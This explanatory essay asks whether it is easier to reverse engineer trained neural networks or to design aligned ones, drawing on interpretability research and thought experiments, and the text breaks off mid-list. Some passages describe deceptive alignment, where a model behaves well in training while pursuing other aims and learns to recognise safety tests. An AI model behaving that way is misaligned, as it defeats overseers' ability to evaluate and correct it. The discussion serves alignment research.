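# Is it easier to understand a trained neural network or to design an aligned one?

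## The question and the background it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in data as numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of words, and multiplies and adds them through several layers. The resulting numbers stand for a label, a move in a game or the next word of a text. A training procedure sets the weights without a person choosing any of them, so the people who build a network do not know how the finished network works. Anyone who wants to rely on it can try to find out how it works after training, or can try to build or train it so that knowing this matters less. Researchers disagree about which is easier, partly because people use the word "design" for two different activities.

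### Where the weights come from

The code that humans write to create a neural network is short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects in photographs, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code for a language model can be short too. In *microgpt*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy fits all the code needed to train and run a small GPT (the type of model behind ChatGPT) into 200 lines of Python, and he regards everything that larger versions add as a matter of efficiency.

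Such a program specifies a training rule and an architecture, meaning the number of neurons and which of them feed into which. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias, which is counted as one of the weights), and applies a fixed function to the total to produce its activation.

The training rule needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, often the average squared error. Gradient descent, the usual method, starts from random weights and calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The method repeats this thousands or millions of times, and nothing in the rule specifies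 what any weight is for.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeats a remark by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that these systems "are grown more than they are built". In a large language model, the grown part consists of billions of numbers learned in training.

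### Nine numbers in plain view

A very small example suggests that trained networks are hard to understand for reasons besides size. In *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025) trained about the smallest network that can do anything interesting. It computes the logical function XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden neurons, A and B, sit between the inputs and the output neuron, which makes six connection weights and three biases. Under gradient descent, the loss hovered around 0.25 for some 70,000 rounds and then dropped towards zero. The paper also reports solutions found by random search, which changes the weights at random and keeps any change that lowers the loss. Here are two of the paper's solutions in full, with the outputs they produce.

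| | Found by gradient descent | Found by random search |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A: weight from input 1, weight from input 2, bias | −6.05, −6.05, 2.36 | −6.20, 5.64, −3.78 |
| Neuron B: weight from input 1, weight from input 2, bias | −4.23, −4.24, 6.29 | 5.91, −5.96, −3.63 |
| Output neuron: weight from A, weight from B, bias | −8.68, 8.46, −3.94 | 8.53, 8.65, −3.68 |
| Output for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0.03, 0.97, 0.97, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.98, 0.98, 0.03 |

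The table specifies both networks completely, but few people will see from it how they work, or that they work differently, without following the arithmetic through. The fixed curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. In the gradient-descent network, both inputs reach each hidden neuron with nearly the same weight, so only their sum matters. Neuron A is active, at 0.91, only when both inputs are 0. Neuron B is active unless both are 1. The output is high when B is active and A is not, so the network in effect checks whether the sum of the inputs is close to one. In the random-search network, the two inputs reach each hidden neuron with opposite signs. Neuron A is active when only input 2 is on, and B when only input 1 is on. The output is high if either neuron is active, so this network in effect checks whether the inputs differ.

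The two checks agree on the four cases in the table but differ on other inputs. Given the inputs 0.5 and 0.5, the gradient-descent network outputs 0.97 and the random-search network outputs 0.03. XOR is not defined for these inputs, so neither output is wrong. Anyone who had worked out the mechanisms could have predicted this difference, which the four test cases don't reveal.

With nine numbers, a patient person can do this with a calculator. Slightly larger networks add a new difficulty because several explanations fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and tested every possible sub-network. They found 85 that reproduce XOR perfectly on their own. On average, logic gates could be assigned to the neurons of each sub-network in 535.8 ways that matched the activations. When they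 widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These are toy networks, and the counts depend on fairly permissive criteria, under which a sub-network qualifies if its outputs match, whether or not the full network relies on it. The number of explanations also fell when one network had to learn several gates at once, so networks that do more may be less ambiguous. Still, Méloux and colleagues could see every weight and run any experiment they liked, and this did not narrow the explanations to one.

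### What researchers look for inside

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Barez and colleagues set two conditions for work to qualify: it must deal with the network's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them. In the XOR network trained by gradient descent, for example, neuron A is active when both inputs are 0, but that is only a correlation. Forcing A to zero raises the output for 00 from 0.03 to 0.99 and barely changes the other three outputs, which is causal evidence that A keeps the output low when both inputs are 0.

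In that network, "both inputs are 0" is a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally. Features in large networks are more varied. Amodei mentions one for wheels in an image model, and one in a language model for genres of music that express discontent. A single neuron may represent a feature, but researchers more often find features as directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons, which can be present more or less strongly. Barez and colleagues ask that the pattern predict when a concept is present, and that strengthening or weakening the pattern change the behaviour connected with that concept. They also allow for features that have no natural description in human terms.

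A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. Amodei recounts that in image models, researchers found a car detector that draws on wheel detectors for the area below the car. He also gives the example of a language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" produces the answer "Austin".

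Researchers mostly find neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If each neuron represented only one feature, reading a network would be tedious but straightforward. The leading explanation for the overlap is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron helps represent several. For example, suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the neurons' activations are 1 and 0. To read off how strongly any feature is present, multiply each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction and add the results. This gives 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for each of the other two, so a rule that ignores negative values identifies the right feature. If two features are present, the rule still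 identifies both, but each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and none can be detected. Superposition therefore works best when features seldom occur together, and it makes neurons harder to interpret because the first neuron, for instance, helps represent all three features.

Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several things even though the network had enough neurons to represent each separately, so mixed neurons alone do not prove superposition. The vocabulary as a whole also rests on assumptions. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many researchers assume that networks hold features, that successive layers combine these in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can understand at some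 level. The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description.

### Alignment and the routes to it

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. A misaligned system may still be very competent. The worry, as Amodei describes it, is that it may take harmful actions its creators did not intend. Most of the difficulty lies in the untested situations. The two XOR networks, for example, perform equally well on all the inputs they were trained on but give opposite outputs at a point between those inputs.

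One way to get a system that people can trust is to reverse engineer a trained network, which means working out how it operates without a designer's plans, because none exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as the same for an engine, a piece of software or a neural network. The investigator breaks the system into parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests them. If a hypothesis fails, either the hypothesis itself or the division into parts was wrong.

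Design from understood parts goes the other way, from functions to weights. To build XOR, a designer could decide that neuron A should mean "at least one input is on", neuron B should mean "both inputs are on", and the output should be "A but not B". Weights of 20 and 20 with a bias of −10 implement A, the same weights with a bias of −30 implement B, and weights of 20 and −20 with a bias of −10 implement the output. The network again has nine numbers, but the designer chose each one for a reason. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) takes this much further, with hand-built networks that can in principle perform any computation a computer can and whose weights all have known functions.

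According to the same paper, this clarity does not carry over to trained networks, and one fundamental limit is that H hidden neurons can be ordered in H! different ways. Calling this a fundamental limit seems too strong, because reordering neurons changes their labels but not the computation. Swapping A and B in the table above, for example, would not make it harder to understand. The entangling of functions within neurons, which the paper also mentions, looks like the harder obstacle.

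In practice, developers try to align language models by training for behaviour. They adjust the weights until the outputs meet a standard, for instance by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for the kind that people prefer. People often call this design, and in a sense it is, because developers carefully design the training process by choosing the examples, the ratings and the loss. But Sharkey and colleagues observe that developers need not understand the mechanisms that training produces, and in almost all cases do not. A loss that scores outputs gives the same score to two mechanisms with the same outputs, so which one the model learns depends on chance and the biases of gradient descent.

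"Is it easier to understand a trained network or to design an aligned one?" therefore contains at least two comparisons. The first is between reverse engineering a network and designing one from understood parts. If either succeeds, someone knows the mechanism, but the two differ in where that person starts. The second is between reverse engineering and training for behaviour, which produce different things. Reverse engineering yields knowledge of a system that may turn out to be misaligned, while training yields a system that may be aligned without anyone knowing why. An argument that settles one comparison may have no bearing on the other. Both comparisons depend on how much a person has to know to count as understanding a network, and how much they have to have chosen to count as designing one.

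The routes also help each other. Lillicrap and Kording remark that a language good enough to describe a trained network would let engineers write such networks directly, without training, so complete success at reverse engineering would also make design possible. Amodei suggests a more modest combination, in which interpretability is like a medical scan and training is like the treatment. Developers would scan the model, train it, and then scan it again to see whether the training worked.

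### What depends on the answer

Research effort is limited, and safety researchers disagree about where to put it. Barez and colleagues report that some interpretability researchers prioritise immediate interventions, such as monitoring a model or steering its behaviour, over waiting for complete understanding. Others want a complete causal account even at great expense. Amodei urged other companies and academic researchers to put more into the field, and bet in 2025 that interpretability could be used to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models within five to ten years. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, holds that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour and counts it as one tool among many. Slow progress in reverse engineering is unfortunate but not an emergency if he is right, and much more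 serious if training for behaviour cannot by itself be trusted in untested situations.

The answer also affects what evidence a developer should have to produce before deploying a system, or even before training it further. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company aspires to make this documentation a safety case, the comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

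The evidence available for such an argument depends on the methods available. Behavioural tests are quick, take few resources and can show that a model has a dangerous ability. Barez and colleagues note that these tests cannot show that a model lacks such an ability, and that a model which passes a safety test may only have learned to recognise tests. They look to mechanistic analysis for evidence that an ability is absent and for guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs, but they grant that it is resource-intensive, is often incomplete and does not guarantee control. Amodei is confident in the field, but in 2025 he opposed a legal requirement to scan models because it was not even clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability when they test a model before release.

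## What counts as understanding and what counts as designing

A law requiring companies to understand their models would need a test of understanding, and researchers have proposed several that give conflicting results. Someone with a perfect copy of a network's weights trivially passes some of these tests and fails others. The word "design" is similarly ambiguous, because a person can know exactly what a system should do without being able to build it, or build it without being able to show that it works.

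### Repairing a radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik used repair as the test of understanding in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), an essay about a broken transistor radio. The radio has about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a reasonably complex cell signalling pathway. Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to understand it with their usual methods. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see which removals stop the music. In the end they have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal.

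Sometimes that would be enough. If a part that is red in the working radios is black and smells of burnt paint in the broken one, a replacement will probably bring the music back. But the radio also has tunable parts, and when several of these are off their proper settings, neither their appearance nor their connections reveal it. An engineer could almost certainly fix the radio all the same. Lazebnik put this down to language: a circuit diagram follows fixed rules, gives a quantity for each part, and lets an engineer recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. (He had lost the diagram of his own radio, which he gave as part of the reason why it was still broken.)

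The language may deserve less credit than he gave it. Schultz (2023) points out in *mSphere of Influence* that a radio, unlike a cell, comes with an instruction manual. Engineers find amplifiers in radios because other engineers put them there. Engineers did not put the mechanisms in a trained network there in the same way. The network resembles the mistuned radio much more than the burnt one, since it consists almost entirely of settings and no single weight looks wrong.

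People also repair and modify things they don't understand. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, replies to Lazebnik that programmers write new apps knowing only how to interact with a phone's existing software, and that biologists who edit genomes work in much the same way. Language models are a harder case. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They used causal tracing to locate each fact. Given a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the undisturbed run back in, a few layers at a time, to find the layers that restore the answer.

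Edits did not work best at the layers where tracing located the facts, though they should have if repair depended on knowing where a fact is. ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer, achieved on average 99% of the possible shift towards a new answer at layer 6, although tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere. At that layer, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. An edit may be able to override a fact without changing the place that holds it, or tracing may measure something other than storage. Either way, a successful repair does not show that the repairer knew how the model worked.

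Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, tighten the test to exclude such lucky repairs. On their definition, someone has reverse engineered a circuit only if a short description of it lets them work out a minimal set of changes that produces a desired new behaviour. Requiring minimal changes rules out swapping the whole circuit for another one, and requiring a short description rules out storing a complete simulation and trying everything. They prove that, under their assumptions, no general procedure can succeed for every circuit and every desired behaviour, although they solve several small examples.

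### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr thought that many explanations failed because they were at the wrong level. A cash register illustrates the three levels that Marr (1982) distinguishes in *Vision*. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. For instance, the order of the goods makes no difference, and a refund cancels a purchase. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers which gears or transistors carry out those steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the machine. Marr thought it useless to try to understand the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that splits a signal into frequencies, from the transistors of the computer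 running it.

At the computational level, the two small XOR networks do the same thing on the four inputs that define XOR. At the implementation level, nine numbers describe each network completely. The networks differ at the algorithmic level, where one checks whether the inputs add up to about one and the other checks whether the inputs differ. A person can therefore know what a network computes and every number in it without knowing which algorithm it uses, and researchers are in roughly this position with language models.

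The top level is still useful. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction that researchers made from the training objective alone, without looking inside the model. A model trained to predict the next piece of text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The prediction does not explain how GPT-4 counts, however.

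Marr's levels are also ambiguous because they can describe either the learning process or the trained network. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), earlier work applied them to the learning process. For a network that learns video games, the computational level was choosing actions that maximise reward, the algorithmic level was the learning algorithm, and the implementation level was the architecture and software. An account can cover all three levels this way without explaining how the trained network picks a move. It also makes it easy to assume that the network's own goal is the one in the training objective, which is what someone worried about alignment wants to check.

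### Predicting interventions

Most mechanistic interpretability uses an easier test than repair. The researcher proposes an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, makes the same change to both and compares the outputs. For the XOR network trained by gradient descent, the hypothesis might be that neuron A stands for "both inputs are 0". The researcher runs the network on 00 but gives A the activation it would have had on 01. With "both inputs are 0" set to false, the proposed algorithm should output 1. The network outputs 0.99, so the hypothesis passes this test.

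In that example each variable has its own neuron. In larger networks a variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first passes the activations through a mathematical map and looks for the variable in the result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They also tested language models with random, untrained weights on finishing a sentence with the right one of two names, which such models cannot do. Their maps still made the models agree with the proposed algorithm in 100% of interventions, so the maps produced the agreement that researchers would have credited to the network.

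Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they encode some things non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for perfect agreement. Training evidently does put something into the network, and we can detect it by how simple a map is enough. A correct prediction is therefore much weaker evidence of understanding if the account behind it can be arbitrarily complicated.

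### Why a perfect copy is not enough

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) considers a radio understood once an engineer has a circuit diagram with enough information to reproduce what the radio does. By this standard, anyone with a copy of a network's weights already understands the network. They can also use the copy to restore a damaged part, and they can predict the effect of any intervention exactly by making the change and running the network. But the copy doesn't show them the algorithm or give any hint about which weights to change to get a different behaviour.

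A simulation that reproduces only the outputs is less useful. Each of the two small networks simulates the other almost perfectly on the four XOR inputs. But forcing neuron A to zero reverses the answer for 00 in one network and barely changes it in the other, so experiments on the simulation would mislead anyone studying the original.

In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) would not count even a perfectly detailed simulation as understanding if running it were the only way to predict what the system does. They borrow a benchmark from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Engineers can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without computing the flow each time. Similarly, someone who knows that the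 gradient-descent network checks the sum of its inputs can tell that 0.3 and 0.7 will give a high output, while someone who has only the weights must redo the arithmetic for every new pair.

This benchmark favours short descriptions, but a short description can still be hard to understand. A zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) therefore score an explanation on its complexity and its faithfulness to the model, and treat interpretation as a search for the best combination of the two. It is harder to say whether a large network has a short and faithful description at all.

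### The argument that trained networks do not compress

Lillicrap and Kording doubt it, starting from the premise that people understand only what they can describe compactly. They base this premise on experience so far and don't claim it is a law. Practitioners feel they understand the code that trains a network because it is short and they can vary it and use it on new problems.

The next premise is that some tasks have compact solutions and others apparently do not. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position at a glance. Writers have long tried to distil the game into books, largely without success, and Lillicrap and Kording think that however many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones will still matter a great deal. They put the number of reasonably probable games at 10^1600,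 based on 800 moves with 100 options each, so an insight that rules out half of them still leaves about 10^1599.7.

Everyday tasks should be worse than Go, because they require many particular facts about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts can't be derived from a principle, so a system that uses them must have stored them. Attempts to shrink networks seem to support this. Networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, are hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the shrunken versions are no more readable than the originals.

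Lillicrap and Kording conclude that no compact account of such a network could also perform its task. The training procedure, by contrast, can be written in a few short equations. This makes the procedure easier to understand than the network it produces, so they suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns before asking how it works. They argue that a brain cannot be summarized the way temperature and pressure summarize a gas, because gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces going back to birth. Still, they allow that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, or that a superhuman AI might understand what humans cannot.

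The number of possible games contributes little to this argument, since one short procedure can add any of infinitely many pairs of numbers. A short program could even play Go perfectly by searching every continuation to the end, but it would take far too long to run. Lillicrap and Kording exclude this solution by asking for an instantaneous judgement. That is reasonable, but it means the description Go lacks is one that is both short and quick to use.

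Go is also evidence against the premise about the world. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game only by playing against itself, so in principle the rules, the training code and the random starting numbers determine all its weights. In the strict sense, the network therefore compresses to a short program, yet it is as opaque as any other. Its opacity cannot come from the messy detail of the world, because its training used nothing from outside the game.

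The weakest step is from "does not compress as a whole" to "cannot be understood". A telephone directory hardly compresses because its entries are arbitrary, but its organisation is simple and everyone understands how it works. A language model might similarly store enormously many arbitrary facts and use a modest number of procedures to retrieve and combine them, as in the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Someone could understand that procedure without knowing any state capitals. Lillicrap and Kording treat the recipe as compressible and the trained network as incompressible, but some parts of the network could be compressible while others are not. Superposition is a reason for caution, since the same neurons may serve both the facts and the procedures.

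Their preference for the recipe also looks less secure on Feynman's benchmark, which would require predicting what training will produce without running it. The training code does not show whether an XOR network will end up checking the sum of its inputs or the difference. Gao and Ganguli mention some general results, such as how a network's functional complexity grows with its depth, but these do not identify the mechanism that a particular run will find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes how and why mechanisms form during training as a rich topic for future work, so the question is still open. People can easily read and reuse the recipe, but for safety they would need to predict what it produces.

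### The reply that networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that trained networks often do well on inputs that were not in their training data. A table of memorised answers would fail on such inputs, so the network must have learned regularities in the data, and regularities make compression possible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. On this view, the internal steps of a network that generalises already amount to an explanation of its answers, and the researcher's job is to extract that explanation.

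This means an explanation of a network can be right or wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. The explanation "It checks whether the inputs differ" is behaviourally faithful to both XOR networks on the four standard inputs, but explanatorily faithful only to the one found by random search. Whether the steps match still depends on what counts as a match, so the difficulty that Sutter and colleagues raised remains.

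The reply makes it plausible that there is something to find, but it doesn't establish that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, and that a network might use "alien concepts" which no human could understand. They conjecture that such concepts play little part in what networks do, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of what matters for a network's behaviour. They offer no argument for the principle, though they regard it as a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability.

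### Understanding everything or establishing one property

A researcher can ask whether a model deceives its users without knowing what it has learned about balloons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that how much detail an explanation needs depends on its purpose, so someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less detail than someone who wants a guarantee.

Some guarantees need almost no understanding. In the gradient-descent XOR network, the output neuron has weights of −8.68 and 8.46 and a bias of −3.94, and the activations of A and B always lie between 0 and 1. The total therefore can't exceed 8.46 − 3.94 = 4.52, so the output can't exceed 0.99 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. Proving this takes only three of the network's parameters and doesn't require knowing what A and B do.

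Deception is much harder to specify, because it depends on a difference between what a system represents as true and what it tells people, which no limit on the output can capture. Barez and colleagues warn that neither training on human ratings nor red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. An investigator would have to find the specific parts of the network that represent whether a statement is true, or whether a test is under way, and see how they affect the answer, but would not have to understand the rest.

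One confirmed case is enough to show that a model deceives, but showing that it never does also requires excluding mechanisms that nobody has thought of, which brings the task closer to understanding the whole network. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue for whole-system understanding on the related ground that testers cannot try every input. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this, but researchers could easily explain it once they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

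The example supports a more modest conclusion than theirs. Researchers explained the failure by understanding a small part of CLIP, but what they learned would not have ruled out other failures elsewhere. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), most current work also deals with fragments and falls short of a holistic account. Understanding fragments helps researchers find a fault but is much less useful for showing that there is none. Even a complete account of a model could miss deception, because people usually deal with a larger system in which the model uses tools or works with other models, and deception could arise from the combination.

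### Specification, construction and assurance

Design also divides into three tasks that can succeed or fail separately. The first is to write a specification, which states what the system must and must not do precisely enough that compliance can be checked. The second is to build a system that meets the specification. The third is to obtain assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system meets it.

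Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists of numbers and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and one line is enough to prove it. The proof is correct, but the program is useless because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Makers of formally verified software, who prove mathematically that their programs meet a specification, run the same risk on a larger scale.

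Suppose the programmer adds the missing requirement and trains a neural network on millions of examples, until it correctly sorts every list of ten numbers that anyone tries. The specification is now right, and the construction may have succeeded too, if the network would sort every such list. But the programmer can't tell this from the tests, because they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible lists. A specification can also be perfect and still not help with construction, as "never lose from a position that you could win" defines excellent play at Go but doesn't suggest any moves.

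Language models have problems with all three tasks. The loss poorly specifies what developers want. GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 is an example, because a preference for common numbers helps a model predict text but makes it worse at counting. The definition of "aligned" is closer to what developers want, but nobody can check a system against it as written. Developers who train for behaviour use examples and ratings in place of the missing specification, let gradient descent construct the system, and then need another source of assurance.

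Building a network from understood parts makes it easier to be confident that it meets a specification, but someone still has to write the specification. Whoever built the XOR network by hand can predict that inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 will produce an output very close to 1. XOR is defined only for inputs of 0 and 1, so its definition doesn't determine whether that output is correct, and knowing more about the network won't either.

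## Arguments that building is easier than taking apart

*Vehicles* (1984), by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, is a book of thought experiments about small imaginary machines. Each of the early machines can be described in a few lines, yet people who watched them move would be inclined to attribute fear, aggression or love to them. Braitenberg concluded that it is easier to invent a mechanism than to work one out from its behaviour, and he called this the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". Sceptics of mechanistic interpretability have since made a similar argument about neural networks.

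### A machine with two wires

One of Braitenberg's vehicles has two sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one of each on either side. Dawson, Dupuis and Wilson (2010), in *From Bricks to Brains*, give instructions for building it from LEGO with light sensors. Each sensor gives a reading from 0 in darkness to 100 in very bright light, and that reading sets the speed of one motor as a percentage of full speed. The core of the program is two endless loops, each with a single command that copies a sensor's reading to a motor.

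Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor reads 60 and the right one 40. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster than the right and the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp. As it gets further away, both readings fall and it slows down. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle veers left and speeds up until it hits the lamp. Teaching notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg's joking diagnosis of the first vehicle as a coward and the second as aggressive. If light slows the motors instead of speeding them up, the uncrossed vehicle turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it, which Braitenberg called love.

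An observer who didn't know how the vehicle was wired might think it recognises lamps and has an attitude towards them. Observers could easily make worse mistakes about the LEGO version. When the builders angled the sensors so that their fields of view overlapped, the crossed vehicle avoided distant lamps and attacked near ones. The program contains no rule about distance, although the behaviour looks as if it follows one.

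Braitenberg's reason for the law is that many mechanisms produce the same behaviour. In a passage quoted in Swarthmore's *Lab 4* (2007), a class exercise, he held that nobody can determine a hidden mechanism exactly "without opening the box". The builder of the LEGO robot, for example, can cross the two cables, or leave them straight and swap two names in the program, and the robot will behave the same either way. An analyst has to consider both designs and many others, while the builder needs only one that works. Braitenberg compared this to the difference between induction, where "one has to search for the way", and deduction, which follows a straight path. He added that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

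Research on crickets suggests that scientists, too, can assume a more complicated mechanism than a behaviour requires. A female cricket finds a mate by moving towards a male's song, and does so poorly if the song's rhythm is wrong. As Dawson and colleagues recount, researchers typically assumed that she had one mechanism for analysing the song and another for locating it. Barbara Webb and a colleague built a robot with only four artificial neurons, two for hearing and two for steering. Each hearing neuron excited the steering neuron on its own side and inhibited the other one. They designed this circuit to locate sounds, but the robot also steered worse when they changed the interval between syllables, and it could choose one song when several were playing. The timing of the neurons made it selective without a separate song analyser. Crickets may still have one, but a much simpler mechanism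 can also produce the behaviour that researchers had taken as evidence for it.

### An open box and a free choice of goal

Braitenberg's observer can only watch from outside, while someone who studies a trained network can read every weight, record every activation and change any of them. This weakens the law considerably as an argument about AI, because mechanisms that no outside observer could tell apart may look quite different from the inside. For example, anyone who opened the two LEGO robots would see at once which one had crossed cables.

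Being able to see inside a system doesn't make it easy to understand, though. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of Brown University course notes, points out that even with a program or wiring diagram, it is hard to explain exactly how a mechanism produces its behaviour, which makes it difficult for engineers to debug their own machines. Méloux and colleagues could see every weight of their tiny XOR networks and still found many explanations that fitted. So part of Braitenberg's reason still holds, but the difficulty is now in interpreting the mechanism rather than getting access to it.

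A second gap in the law is that it doesn't address how hard it is to build a machine to meet a goal. Braitenberg's inventor connects some parts and watches what happens, which is much easier, and Braitenberg remarked that the results often go beyond the plan. Dawson and colleagues describe a student who built two of the LEGO vehicles and put a light on the back of one so that the other would follow it closely in a "robot convoy", but it never did. She made stronger lights with their own battery packs, which didn't help, and she became very frustrated. The goal was not absurd, since their book also reports a vehicle that followed another machine with a light on it. Onlookers pointed out that her robots were interacting in complicated and interesting ways, though not in the way she wanted.

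Dawson and colleagues conclude that this kind of research goes better without a design goal. That may be good advice for psychologists, but it doesn't help anyone who wants an aligned AI system. Invention is easy partly because the inventor accepts whatever results, whereas alignment is a goal set in advance.

Chialvo (2008), in *Emergent complexity*, argues that nobody can invent the structure of a system with very many interacting parts, and that the structure has to emerge from the interactions. He describes a simulated ant colony in which each ant repeatedly chooses one of the eight neighbouring squares according to the scent on each, and leaves a little scent itself. Depending on two settings of the ants' sense of smell, the colony wanders at random, forms trails or freezes into clumps. The rule is easy to write down, but nothing in it refers to trails. To learn which settings produce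 them, researchers had to simulate the colony or analyse it mathematically as a whole.

Training a neural network is closer to setting up the ant colony than to wiring one of Braitenberg's vehicles. Dawson and colleagues connect Braitenberg's approach with the philosopher Giambattista Vico, who believed in the early eighteenth century that people could understand only what they had made. Trained networks don't fit neatly into Vico's view, because people made the training procedure but not the mechanism it produced. The law gives some support to designing from understood parts, at least for small machines, but hardly any to training for behaviour.

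### Cars and elephants

In *Cars and Elephants* (2022), the AI researcher David Krueger makes the argument about AI directly. He imagines someone who wants a car that is safe to drive. They could repair a broken-down car with some bad parts, or they could study an elephant in perfect working order and tinker with it until its behaviour was safer and more predictable. The elephant stands for a trained neural network. The car stands for an approach Krueger associates with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, divides the system into modules and uses formal methods to prove things about it.

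Krueger distinguishes two claims about systems at the level of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as broadly capable as people). Weak tractability is the claim that such systems are "interpretable in principle", meaning that people with suitable tools and guidance could actually come to understand everything about how one works. Strong tractability is the claim that "We can build interpretable AGI-level systems without sacrificing too much competitiveness". His argument can be set out in four premises.

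1. If strong tractability is true, then simple principles that people can recognise underlie intelligent behaviour.
2. People already have many ideas about what some of those principles are, from older symbolic AI and other fields.
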